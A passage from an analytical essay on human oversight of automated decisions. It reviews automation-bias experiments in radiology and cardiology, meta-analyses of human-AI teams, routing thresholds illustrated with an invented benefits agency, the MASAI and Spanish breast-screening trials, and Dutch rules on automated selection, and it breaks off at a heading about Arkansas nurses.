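When the caseworker sees the output, she needs to know what a score of 82 means and how often the system is wrong at that score. The form of the output also matters. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI in medical diagnosis, hypothesizes that doctors can check a mark on a scan with little effort by looking at the marked area, but that checking a complete diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as starting from nothing. This fits the caseworker's position, because she has to work out the claimant's income to test the conclusion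 "refuse".

She then needs evidence that the system did not have or did not use, and enough time to read it. If she looks only at the income figure that produced the score, she will reach the same answer. Reviewers commonly fail here because they stop looking too soon. Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham tracked the eye movements of ten professional readers of mammograms (breast X-rays). They read 60 examinations without AI and again six weeks later with a commercial system that marked suspicious areas. The system failed to mark 14 of the cancers. On those cases the readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they found, fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it, according to *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie.

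The readers also looked at these images slightly less, with 0.44 fixations per second instead of 0.47. Detection fell much more than that, so some readers may have looked at the cancer and dismissed it because the system had not marked it. With AI, the readers cleared 39% of the healthy breasts that the system had wrongly marked, up from 21% without it. Practice might explain part of that improvement, since everyone read without AI first, but it can't explain why they missed more cancers.

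A person forms a view by settling on an answer from the evidence. Anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees, can interfere with this. A caseworker who first sees a recommendation to refuse a claim may then read the payslips for signs that the claimant earns too much. One remedy is to hide the recommendation until she has given her own answer, a technique psychologists call cognitive forcing.

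Filippo Pesapane's team in Milan tested six breast radiologists, showing them an AI system's advice either before or after they made their own reading. The team shifted 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category, so that they were wrong but plausible. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that the radiologists followed the wrong advice in 36.1% of cases when they saw it first. When they saw it second, they abandoned a correct reading for it almost as often, in 33.9% of cases.

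When the caseworker and the system disagree, the hard part is judging which of them is wrong. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, an article by three oversight researchers, imagines a diagnostic system that is right in 90% of cases and doctors who are right in 80%, and asks how often the doctors could recognise its mistakes. If the diagnosis is yes or no and their errors are independent, a doctor and the system will disagree on 26 of every 100 patients on average. The system will be right in 18 of those cases and the doctor in eight.

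A doctor who always insists on her own answer makes 20 errors per 100 patients, while one who always accepts the system's answer makes ten, the same as the system alone. To improve on the system, a doctor must overrule it more often in the eight cases where only the system is wrong than in the 18 where only she is wrong. She can't tell these cases apart by her general confidence. She needs a specific reason to overrule the system, comparable to the words "back pay" on a payslip.

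A reviewer who finds the right answer may still not act on it. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* simulated breast imaging with trainee radiologists and compared how they classified an image with what they recommended for the patient. When the AI's risk estimate was wrong but the trainees still classified the image correctly, they changed the patient's management to match the estimate 19.4% of the time. They chose the right management despite a wrong classification in 4.3% of evaluations. A caseworker could likewise notice the lump sum and still refuse the claim, perhaps because she fears the consequences if the system turns out to be right.

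The record should show the caseworker's reasons and, if possible, the answer she gave before seeing the recommendation. Without that earlier answer, nobody can tell how often the system changed her mind for the worse.

A record can make a decision look better supported than it is. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists reassessed mammograms after seeing an AI's output. Some changed only their confidence, and said this was mainly because they trusted the AI more than their first judgment. A colleague who later reads "high confidence" in such a file may believe that two independent opinions agreed.

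### Following wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated output even when other available evidence contradicts it. Frequent agreement with a tool is not enough to establish this bias, because people would also frequently follow a tool that was usually right. EDPS's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) describes a risk tool that police in Durham, England, deployed in 2017 to help decide what to do with suspects. The paper nonetheless calls it a classic case of automation bias because officers frequently followed the tool's recommendation. To detect the bias, researchers need outputs that they know to be wrong, so they usually insert wrong outputs themselves.

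Psychologists first described the tendency in aviation, and evidence from medicine goes back at least two decades. *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020) cites 2004 research in which experienced physicians failed to overrule 33% to 48% of a system's incorrect advice on mammograms. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2023) announced the results of the experiment that people now cite most often. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists received suggestions that supposedly came from an AI.

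The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Sánchez reports that inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly, so they still misrated most of the mammograms with wrong suggestions.

The experiment used no real AI, and a system that was wrong in 12 of 40 cases would be far worse than those in clinical use. The results show that radiologists can be misled, but not how often this happens in a clinic. The two 2026 experiments with mammograms support the same conclusion. Chen's team used a real product and compared the same readers with and without it. Pesapane's team planted subtler errors and got a smaller effect, although even their most experienced radiologists followed wrong advice in 30.0% of the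 cases where they saw it first. There were only two radiologists at each level of experience, so the differences between levels could easily be due to chance.

Training does not remove the problem. In another trial that Sánchez reviews, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six written cases with help from a language model. The researchers put serious errors into the advice that some of them received on three cases, and these physicians reasoned less accurately than the rest. All 44 had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse.

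The problem may not be specific to machines. Sánchez also describes an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, attributed either to an AI or to a human expert. The advice impaired their diagnoses to a similar extent in both cases. In a study of public administration, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc showed people in the Netherlands a prediction about a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence. Participants were no more likely to follow the prediction when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert, and the researchers concluded that there was no evidence of automation bias.

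This is compatible with the mammography results, because Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested whether people give a machine's advice more weight than a person's, while the radiology experiments tested whether wrong advice leads people to wrong answers. Both sets of results would make sense if people defer to advice in general. A claimant would lose her money whether the wrong advice came from a machine or a person, but this explanation suggests that an agency could have the same trouble with recommendations from a senior colleague.

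### Following advice that fits a stereotype

In their second experiment, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants followed a prediction of poor performance more readily when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. The researchers call this selective adherence, the tendency to follow advice when it matches a stereotype and question it when it doesn't. The source of the advice, an algorithm or an expert, again made no significant difference.

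They then repeated the design with Dutch civil servants and did not find selective adherence. They ran this third experiment shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities had relied on an algorithm with discriminatory effects. The researchers suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination, which is plausible but hard to test afterwards. The evidence for selective adherence in these experiments therefore comes from members of the public, not from the officials who would review real cases.

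The possibility still matters, because average accuracy can hide it. Suppose the agency's 50 wrong refusals are split equally between two ethnic groups. A caseworker who corrects 15 of the 25 in one group and five of the 25 in the other has corrected 40% overall, as in the earlier example. Her overall error rate looks the same as that of a colleague who treats both groups alike. The agency would see the problem only if it calculated *c* and *f* separately for each group, which would require it to know each claimant's ethnic group.

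### A heart-sound system that stopped working

Most of these experiments kept the system's accuracy constant. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, reduced it in steps to see whether doctors would notice. Their 48 participants listened to 40 recorded heart sounds and classified each as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI. The paper calls all of them physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students, 19 were junior doctors still working under supervision, and 11 were experienced.

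The researchers told the participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but they had edited its answers so that it was right on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the second ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the on-screen picture of the sound also came from a different recording, as an extra sign that something was wrong. Half the participants saw the AI's answer before they heard the recording. The other half listened and gave an answer first, then saw the AI's answer and could revise their own.

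In the first block, the AI was right 90% of the time, and the participants who used it were right 81% of the time. By the review formula, they must have changed at least 9.5% of its correct answers to wrong ones, and more if they caught its one mistake. As the AI deteriorated, they did better than the AI but worse than people working without it. In the last block, when all of its advice was wrong, they were right 58% of the time and would have done better to ignore it.

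Answering first did not help, contrary to the researchers' prediction. Over the whole experiment the two groups performed about equally, and in the last block those who had answered first scored 52%, against 65% for those who had seen the AI's answer first.

The participants' confidence ratings offer a possible explanation. In the group that answered first, accuracy before seeing the AI's answer stayed about the same throughout, but confidence in those answers fell, and it fell sooner than trust in the AI. The participants seem to have taken the growing number of disagreements as a sign that they were getting worse, which would have been reasonable if the AI really had been 96% accurate. Schlicker and colleagues treat this explanation as tentative.

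Only six of the 48 participants mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable, and 18 said so when the researchers asked directly about changes. The AI's right answers fell from nine to six in the second block, and three extra mistakes are hard to spot for someone who is unsure of her own answers. A hospital that collected results from many doctors would be more likely to notice the change.

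The experiment has several weaknesses as a guide to practice. The AI always got worse in the same order and much faster than most real systems would. The mismatched pictures appeared only when the AI's accuracy was already zero, so nobody can separate their effect from that of the wrong advice. Nearly half of the participants had no professional experience, although the results did not depend on experience. But answering first also failed in the Milan experiment, where experienced specialists gave up correct readings.

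### Better than whom?

Schlicker and colleagues propose two standards for successful oversight. The person and the AI together should do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than the person alone. Their participants did not outperform the AI in the first block and fell below unaided performance in the later ones. Other experiments found better results on the second standard.

*AutoAnalysis* (2026) is an automated meta-analysis that adds new experiments from across the field as they appear. It reports differences as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two averages in standard deviations, where about 0.5 counts as medium. Across 1,955 results, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53. Across the 171 results that also measured the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone, by 0.35. A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone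 had found a gain of 0.64 and a shortfall of 0.23, mostly with older kinds of AI, so the pattern has persisted since generative models arrived.

*From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) gives a case in which people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 69%. An organisation that had relied on people would gain 14 percentage points of accuracy by giving them the AI, while one that could have let the AI decide alone would lose four by adding people. Both organisations could call the arrangement human oversight, but they would disagree about whether it improved accuracy.

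Whether a person and an AI do better together depends largely on which of them is better at the task. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that in the 2024 meta-analysis, combinations beat the better partner by 0.46 where people were more accurate than the AI, and fell short by 0.54 where the AI was more accurate. This fits the review formula, because a reviewer checking a strong system has few errors to correct and many right answers they could wrongly change. The losses also occurred mainly in tasks that involved making decisions, which is what reviewers do.

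But the averages are a poor guide to any particular office because the results vary widely. About 93% of the variation in *AutoAnalysis* reflects real differences between studies rather than chance. People can also fail by trusting the system too little. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites a study in which AI predictions did not improve radiologists' average performance because the radiologists gave them too little weight. In a trial that Sánchez describes, 50 physicians worked through complex written cases, some with access to GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. Those with access scored 76% and those without it 74%, while the model alone scored 92%.

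Most of these experiments also gave participants little opportunity to learn. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examined the 2024 data and found that only ten of the 74 studies had conditions in which participants learned how their decisions turned out. It found tentative evidence that people and AI did better together with this feedback, but no study had varied feedback experimentally. The caseworkers at the benefits agency may also get little feedback. If a claimant never appeals a wrong refusal, the caseworker who approved it doesn't find out that it was wrong.

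### What explanations and confidence scores add

Designers often try to help reviewers by showing a confidence score or an explanation with each output. The EDPS recommends both, and Dratsch, according to RSNA, suggested showing the probability of each output to reduce automation bias. But according to Big Medium's *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful*, Vaccaro and colleagues found that, on average, neither had a significant effect on how well people and AI performed together, and advised researchers to pay them less attention.

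A confidence score can help if it tends to be lower when the system is wrong. Suppose that 100 of the agency's 1,000 recommendations have low confidence scores, and that these contain 30 of the 50 errors. A caseworker who overrides only within this group, catching 40% of wrong recommendations and spoiling 3% of right ones, corrects 12 and spoils about two. The total number of errors falls from 50 to about 40. When she applied the same abilities to all 1,000 recommendations, it rose to 58.5. But this works only if the scores reflect the real chance of error, and she never corrects the 20 errors outside the group. Errors from the old back-pay fault would probably have been among them, because the system treated the lump sum as ordinary income, which would not have lowered its confidence score.

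Explanations worked better in the Milan experiment. When the radiologists also saw heatmaps, which colour the parts of the image that most influenced the system, they followed wrong advice about half as often. The rate fell from 36.1% to 17.8% when the advice came first and from 33.9% to 17.2% when it came second. But the radiologists used the heatmaps in the last of three phases, so they may have improved through practice. The researchers also created the errors by changing the recommended category. If the heatmaps still reflected the system's original answer, the radiologists could have noticed a mismatch that a real error would not produce.

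Sánchez is more sceptical of explanations, many of which are approximations that another program computes after the system has produced its answer. Different methods can give contradictory explanations of the same output, and a small change in the input can change the explanation. So a persuasive explanation may increase a reviewer's trust without helping her tell correct outputs from incorrect ones.

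The content of an explanation probably matters more than whether one is given. A caseworker who reads "income above the limit" learns nothing she could not infer from the recommendation. If she reads "counted a payment of £2,000 on 12 March as regular monthly income", she can check the payslip for that payment and see that it was a single lump sum.

### Losing the skill to check

A reviewer who depends on a system may gradually lose the ability to work without it, and she needs that ability to notice when the system is wrong. Sánchez's search found only one study, by Budzyń and colleagues in 2025, that directly measured this loss among physicians. It took place at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. The study included 19 experienced endoscopists and only the colonoscopies they performed without the AI.

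In the three months before the centres introduced the AI, the endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures. In the three months afterwards, the rate was 22.4% of 648 procedures. The 95% confidence interval for this six-point fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the true fall could be slight or very large. The study did not randomly assign endoscopists to use AI, and the patients or the season may have differed between the two periods. Three months is also too short to show whether any loss would last, or whether the endoscopists had forgotten how to look or were looking less carefully.

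Patients may still be better off while the AI is working. In a randomised trial of 685 patients that Sánchez also reviews, AI raised the share of colonoscopies that found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. The loss of skill would matter when the AI fails, is unavailable, or misses something that an endoscopist who had kept in practice would have seen. Trainees, by contrast, may never acquire the skill if they have always worked with the system.

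This gives organisations another reason to have reviewers answer first, even though doing so did not improve accuracy with heart sounds. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that answering first may help preserve diagnostic skills, but takes extra time. An agency could get some of the same benefit by having caseworkers decide a few claims each week without seeing a score, which would also let the agency measure how accurate they are on their own.

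### What a laboratory task leaves out

In 2022, Green concluded from the research then available that people cannot reliably perform the oversight that policies require of them. Newer experiments mostly support that conclusion for the tasks they tested. They are weaker evidence about professionals who know their cases, because an experiment usually removes the knowledge that gives a professional an advantage over the system.

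The participants in the heart-sound trial never met a patient. They knew each patient's age group, sex and the recording's location on the chest, but not their blood pressure or medical history. A family doctor might remember that a patient had a murmur as a child and became breathless on the stairs last week. A caseworker might have spoken to a claimant's employer. The system's data would include neither piece of information, and either could justify an override. The 2024 meta-analysis found gains where people were more accurate than the AI, which suggests that such knowledge can be valuable, but it does not show how often professionals have it or use it well.

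Experimenters also have to make errors common, or they would need thousands of cases to study a few errors. In the Milan experiment, half of the mammograms showed cancer and 30% of the recommendations were deliberately wrong, but both are rare in real screening. The results could be biased in either direction. Radiologists who see wrong advice every few minutes have a chance to become suspicious, while those who see it once a month may have stopped expecting it. But researchers also tend to plant errors that are hard to see, and some errors that real systems make are obvious to anyone who knows the patient.

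Laboratory studies also lack real consequences. No patient suffers if a participant misses a planted cancer, which may make her less careful, and no manager complains if she overrides the system. Participants in the heart-sound trial could replay each recording as often as they liked in a quiet room, whereas the caseworker has 18 minutes, a queue of other claims and a telephone to answer. Laboratory results could therefore overstate or understate how well the caseworker checks a recommendation. Override records from working agencies and hospitals cover decisions made under these pressures, but they rarely show what the right decision would have been.

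## How routing rules decide which cases a person sees

Even a reviewer who never makes a mistake can correct errors only in the cases she sees. A routing rule, often a score threshold, determines which cases reach a person and how closely that person examines them. The benefits agency, for example, pays every claim that scores below 70 and sends the rest to its two caseworkers.

Suppose in a bad month the system wrongly assesses 400 of the 10,000 claims. The rule sends 1,000 claims to the caseworkers, including 240 of the wrong ones, and they correct half of these. The agency corrects 120 of its 400 errors, or 30%. Even flawless caseworkers would have corrected only 240, because the other 160 errors are among the 9,000 claims that nobody reads.

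Let *r* be the share of all errors that the rule sends to a person and *c*, as before, the share of wrong outputs that reviewers correct. The agency then corrects *r* × *c* of all errors, here 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. Since *c* cannot exceed 1, case-level oversight can correct at most a share *r* of all errors. An inspector who watched only the caseworkers would see them correct half of the errors sent to them and could easily overestimate how well the agency was doing.

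This is quite a good rule. Using the score, caseworkers see six times as many errors as they would in a random tenth of the claims, which would contain about 40. But the errors they see are all wrongful refusals, and underpaid claimants still get no check.

### Moving the threshold

The agency could have caseworkers read every claim that scores 60 or more, while still proposing to pay those below 70. The table uses invented error counts to show what might happen at different thresholds. The two caseworkers have 18,000 minutes a month between them.

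| Staff read claims scoring at least | Claims read | Errors among them (the ceiling) | Errors corrected if staff catch half | Minutes per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 400 | 130 | 65 | 45 |
| 70 | 1,000 | 240 | 120 | 18 |
| 60 | 2,000 | 300 | 150 | 9 |
| 40 | 4,000 | 350 | 175 | 4.5 |
| 0 | 10,000 | 400 | 200 | 1.8 |

Each step down the table raises the ceiling by less per extra claim, because claims with lower scores are less often wrong. About one in four claims above the threshold of 70 is wrong, compared with one in 17 between 60 and 70 and one in 120 below 40.

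Staff are unlikely to keep catching half of the errors as the time per claim shrinks. At a threshold of 60, they have nine minutes for each claim and must catch more than 40% of the 300 errors to correct more than the 120 they did before. If they catch only 35%, they correct 105. The agency could then accurately report that people review twice as many claims, even though fewer claimants get the right result.

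### Readers, queues and defaults

The agency could also use the extra work for a second reading of the same claims. If two caseworkers independently read each of the 1,000 flagged claims, and each catches half of the errors, together they catch three quarters, or 180. Lowering the threshold to 60 takes the same 2,000 readings but yields 150 corrections. In practice the second reading would add less, because an error that one caseworker misses is often hard for another to see. It is still the better choice if the second caseworker catches more than a quarter of the errors the first one missed.

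The order of the queue matters when staff can't finish it. Suppose they start with the highest scores and read only 900 of the 1,000 claims by the end of the month. The remaining 100 are closest to the threshold. If the agency refuses unread claims by default, these claimants lose their money even though the rule marked their claims for human review. If it pays unread claims by default, some of the money goes to people who are not eligible. If it leaves them waiting, eligible people go without help with the rent.

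Social networks use similar rules to moderate posts. Clyde (2021), in *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability*, points out that software first decides which posts look suspect, then which of those to remove immediately and which to send to a moderator. The moderator therefore cannot restore a harmless post that the software has already removed or catch a harmful one that it has overlooked.

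A good score can direct reviewers to the cases most likely to contain errors. The agency's caseworkers read a tenth of the claims and see 60% of the errors. Clyde underrates this when concluding that human review cannot keep up with automation, and that a company with enough reviewers to do the job properly would not need the software. But Clyde is right to hold the people who design the review process responsible for the unseen cases, since the moderators never had a chance to decide them.

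### Human for some people, automated for others

A process with several stages can give some people a careful human review and others none. Suppose an employer receives 500 applications. Software rejects 400 based on a score, and a recruiter reads the other 100 thoroughly before choosing whom to interview. The employer can truthfully say that a person makes its hiring decisions, but no person took part in rejecting the 400.

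Binns and Veale (2021) call this selective automation on subsets of people. In *Is That Your Final Decision?*, they identify it as one of five complications in applying Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's restriction on solely automated decisions, to such processes. In a review of the article on the legal site Jotwell, Mireille Hildebrandt explains that an organisation can add human input to a process as a whole and still leave some people without its protection.

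The employer and the benefits agency both leave most cases to software. Most claimants whose cases no person at the agency sees get the money they asked for, while all applicants whose cases no person at the employer sees are rejected. The share of cases that people review is therefore a poor measure of protection unless we also know what happens to the rest.

An early automated step can rule out later outcomes. The recruiter has full authority over her 100 applications, but she cannot hire someone whose application she never receives. A regulator who examined only her work would find nothing wrong. Binns and Veale also warn that focusing on the final step may distract from the importance of the earlier ones.

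The remaining two complications concern the wording of the law. It is unclear whether the decision in such a process is the score, the shortlist or the job offer. The CJEU later partly answered this question in its SCHUFA judgment, for scores on which someone else strongly relies. It is also unclear whether the process must actually affect the person significantly, or whether it is enough that it could have. Binns and Veale doubt that courts or regulators can find clear, fair and consistent answers for many realistic cases.

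The test for case-level oversight avoids some of this difficulty because it applies to one person at a time. Of the 500 applicants, only the 100 sent to the recruiter had someone who could have decided their case differently.

### One radiologist or two

Breast screening programmes in Europe normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. Radiologists are scarce in many countries, so a Swedish trial called MASAI tested a rule that gives most mammograms only one reader. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites to standard double reading or AI-supported reading.

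*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes a rule that routed scans by risk. A commercial AI system scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. For roughly the riskiest 1%, radiologists had instructions to recall the woman for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. The 368 scans for which the AI produced no score went to standard double reading. A software failure therefore led to more human attention, unlike at an agency that refuses unread claims by default.

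The researchers also wanted the score to influence the radiologists, who could see it while they read. The AI's marks on suspicious areas stayed hidden until the end of the reading. Knowing that cancer is rare among low-scoring scans should lead radiologists to raise fewer false alarms there, and knowing that it is more common among high-scoring scans should help them miss fewer cancers. Experiments with planted errors treat this kind of influence as a danger, but the trial used it deliberately.

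In January 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the final results, which covered interval cancers. These are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years. The table combines these figures with the earlier ones from Hernström and colleagues.

| Outcome | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
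|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms among them | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms. The difference in interval cancers could be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.65 to 1.18. That range excludes the 20% increase the trial was designed to rule out, so on this measure the evidence that the new rule is no worse is stronger than the evidence that it is better.

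Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but based on the rates, there were only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Radiologists might have found some of the others at the next screening, and some might never have caused harm. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts, which are the most likely to be harmless, but they found nine more of intermediate grade.

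The trial tested the routing rule together with the visible scores and the marks on the images, so nobody can say how much each contributed. The marks may have helped radiologists find more cancers, and the loss of the second reader may have made them miss others. A hospital that adopted only the routing rule could not expect the same results.

About 92% of the women in the AI group had one reader instead of two. The AI group did better on average, but a woman would have been worse off if her only reader missed a low-scoring cancer that a second would have spotted. No one can identify such a woman, because the second reading never took place. Radiologists found fewer invasive lobular cancers, which can look subtle on a mammogram, in the AI group (31) than with double reading (40). The difference could well be due to chance, but a better average can hide this kind of loss.

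The radiologists were instructed to recall all the scans in the highest-risk group except the obvious false alarms, but they recalled only 38.9% of the 655. Recalling every one would have sent about 400 more women for tests. The low number of false alarms therefore depended on radiologists who could, and often did, reject the AI's warning.

The results also seem to have improved during the trial. Sánchez reports that among the first 80,033 women, screening found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without it. In the full trial, the figures were 6.4 and 5.0. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists may have learned to work with the system and come to trust it more as they saw the results of further tests on recalled women.

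A 44% cut in readings reduces radiologists' total working time by less than 44%. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, a Norwegian study, puts the time for one screening reading at 30 to 60 seconds. At that speed, the 48,444 readings that MASAI avoided would have taken between 400 and 800 hours over 20 months. The study calculated that even halving the number of readings would have a low to moderate effect on radiologists' total workload at Norwegian breast centres, because they have many other duties.

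According to the review *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, AI-assisted reading in Denmark raised detection from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screens, lowered false positives from 2.39% to 1.63%, and cut radiologists' reading workload by a third.

### Scans that no radiologist reads

A Spanish trial went further than MASAI by testing a rule under which radiologists do not read low-risk scans at all. Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* that they applied this rule and standard double reading in parallel to the scans of 31,301 women. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that radiologists read about a third of the examinations under the new rule.

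Detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women and the radiologists' workload fell by 63.6%, according to the summary in cancer.fr's *Dépistage, diagnostic, pronostic*. But recalls rose by 14.8%, and the trial did not show that the new rule was acceptable on that measure. Both increases occurred with ordinary digital mammograms. With tomosynthesis, which builds a three-dimensional image, both rates stayed stable. The same routing rule can therefore affect women differently depending on which machine is used to examine them.

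The trial also applied double reading to every woman, so two radiologists still looked at the scans the AI had excluded. This made the trial a safe way to test the rule, but a hospital that adopted the rule would lose that safeguard.

Researchers have also used past cases to estimate what such a threshold would miss. *AI performance by mammographic density in a retrospective cohort study* covers 99,489 women in Norway's screening programme, in whom radiologists had found 688 cancers. If radiologists had skipped the scans that scored 1 to 5, they would have read 55.4% fewer scans and missed 15 of those cancers (2.2%). If they had also skipped scores of 6 and 7, they would have read another 15,297 fewer scans and missed six more cancers, or one for every 2,550 scans.

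At the stricter setting, the radiologists could still have caught up to almost 97% of the cancers they had originally found, while reviewers at the invented benefits agency could have caught at most 60% of errors. How well a routing rule works depends on how well its score identifies the cases that need review. The radiology figures count only cancers that radiologists detected, so they do not show how many others the AI might have found.

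The Norwegian researchers also tried a rule that left scans unread by a person up to a score of 7 for most women and up to 9 for those with the densest breast tissue. Compared with a single threshold of 7, this left another 1,268 scans unread, including two from women with cancer, or one cancer for every 634 additional scans. Under this rule, a woman with a score of 8 would have her scan read by a person unless she had the densest breast tissue.

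Whether European hospitals may adopt such rules could depend on what counts as oversight. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* interprets the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, as requiring humans to oversee AI decisions in health care. It adds that "overseen" still needs to be defined, and that the definition might allow AI alone to read low-risk mammograms. The Spanish rule is ruled out if a person has to look at each scan, but it may be acceptable if a hospital can oversee the system by setting the threshold and monitoring interval cancers.

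England began a larger trial in November 2026. It will test whether software can replace the second human reader of each mammogram (Yesil, *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial*, 2026). The trial will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years and cost £10 million (CNA, *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial*, 2026).

### When selection is itself a burden

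In screening, an extra human reader usually helps the patient. A taxpayer or benefit claimant may not welcome extra attention from an official, because it can lead to questions, delays and an investigation.

The Dutch tax authority runs every income tax return through a set of selection rules. If no rule applies, the computer issues the tax assessment by itself. If one does, the return can go to an official for a manual check. A rule might select first-time homeowners because they often make mistakes. In 2024 the government asked the Dutch data protection authority whether this practice needed a specific law.

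Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024) concludes that a public body can select people automatically without a specific law if consequences follow only after meaningful human intervention. The official must know how the selection rule works and be able to judge whether the selection was right in each case. If the computer in effect decides who gets a home visit, and the official does not understand the rule, the decision is still fully automated and needs a specific law.

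The regulator sets four further conditions. The public body must examine and address the risk of discrimination in advance and check periodically whether discrimination occurs anyway. The selection must not automatically have other significant effects, which could happen if the body stored the result or shared it with other agencies. The body must also make the selection sufficiently clear to the person concerned.

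The advice treats everyone who goes through the selection as profiled. If a system flags 1% of applications as risky, it has given the other 99% a low-risk profile. But the regulator considers that this profile does not significantly affect an unflagged taxpayer, because the assessment follows the return. The automated assessment does have a legal effect, so the law must still provide safeguards, and the regulator finds that general Dutch administrative law does.

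This reasoning works less well for a taxpayer who has forgotten to claim a deduction, because her return also passes unread and she pays too much. The regulator partly answers this objection by saying that public bodies should not use automation only to protect themselves, and that their systems should also flag signs that a citizen has made a mistake to her own disadvantage. At the benefits agency, such a rule would send likely underpayments to a caseworker.

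A claimant whom the system flags may have to find documents, answer questions and wait for her money before any official has decided anything about her. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the regulator, does not normally regard a foreseeable, routine check as a significant effect, even if it takes time and effort. It also does not count the greater chance that a real mistake will be found. But if being flagged one year leads to being flagged and fully checked in the following years, the combined burden can be significant, and the tax authority must change or abolish the rule that causes it. Binns and Veale raised the question of whether potential effects count as well as realised ones, and the regulator considers both.

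In 2020 a Dutch court recognised that selection can affect people before any sanction follows. The case concerned SyRI, a government system that combined personal data to detect possible welfare fraud. According to *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (2025), the court held that submitting a risk report about someone had a significant effect on that person but no legal effect. The court did not decide whether SyRI met the full definition of automated decision-making, because it judged the case under the right to private life.

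Careful review of each case cannot correct for a rule that selects cases unfairly. Suppose that 1,000 people in each of two neighbourhoods claim housing support, and 40 in each claim too much. A rule flags 20% of claimants in the first neighbourhood and 5% in the second, and within each it does no better than chance at picking out the excessive claims. As a result, 200 people have to produce documents in the first neighbourhood and only 50 in the second. Caseworkers who make no mistakes will find about eight excessive claims in the first and two in the second. If the agency then uses these results to update its rule, the first neighbourhood will appear to have four times as many excessive claims.

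Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026), which covers harm from risk profiling in nine countries, objects to the practice itself and describes its biases as unavoidable. If that is right, reviewing cases after they are selected cannot make risk profiling acceptable. The Dutch conditions are instead based on the assumption that testing can prevent discrimination. Random selection would spread the burden of checks evenly, but caseworkers at the benefits agency would find about 40 errors per 1,000 checks instead of 240, so more people would be checked for each error found.

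The Dutch tax authority had done little of the testing that the advice requires. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Bijlagen bij brief van 8 augustus 2025* (2025) reports that the authority was using more than 100 selection tools, the oldest from the mid-1990s. By the authority's account, more than three quarters involved human intervention and nearly 15% involved none. Selecting cases without a human is not always unlawful, since some selections have no significant effect. But the authority had carried out a data protection impact assessment for fewer than 10% of the tools and had tested very few for bias.

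For more than half of the tools, the selection criteria rested on general experience or had no recorded basis. This also weakens the human check that the advice relies on, because an official can hardly judge whether an assumption holds for a particular taxpayer if nobody wrote it down.

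## What it costs a professional to disagree

A professional may receive a case under a routing rule, see that the system is wrong, and still let its output stand. Her choice depends partly on what her organisation demands of anyone who overrides the system. Some professionals cannot override it at all. Others need a colleague's permission, have to do extra work, or miss a target if they take the time to disagree.

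### Arkansas takes the decision away from nurses

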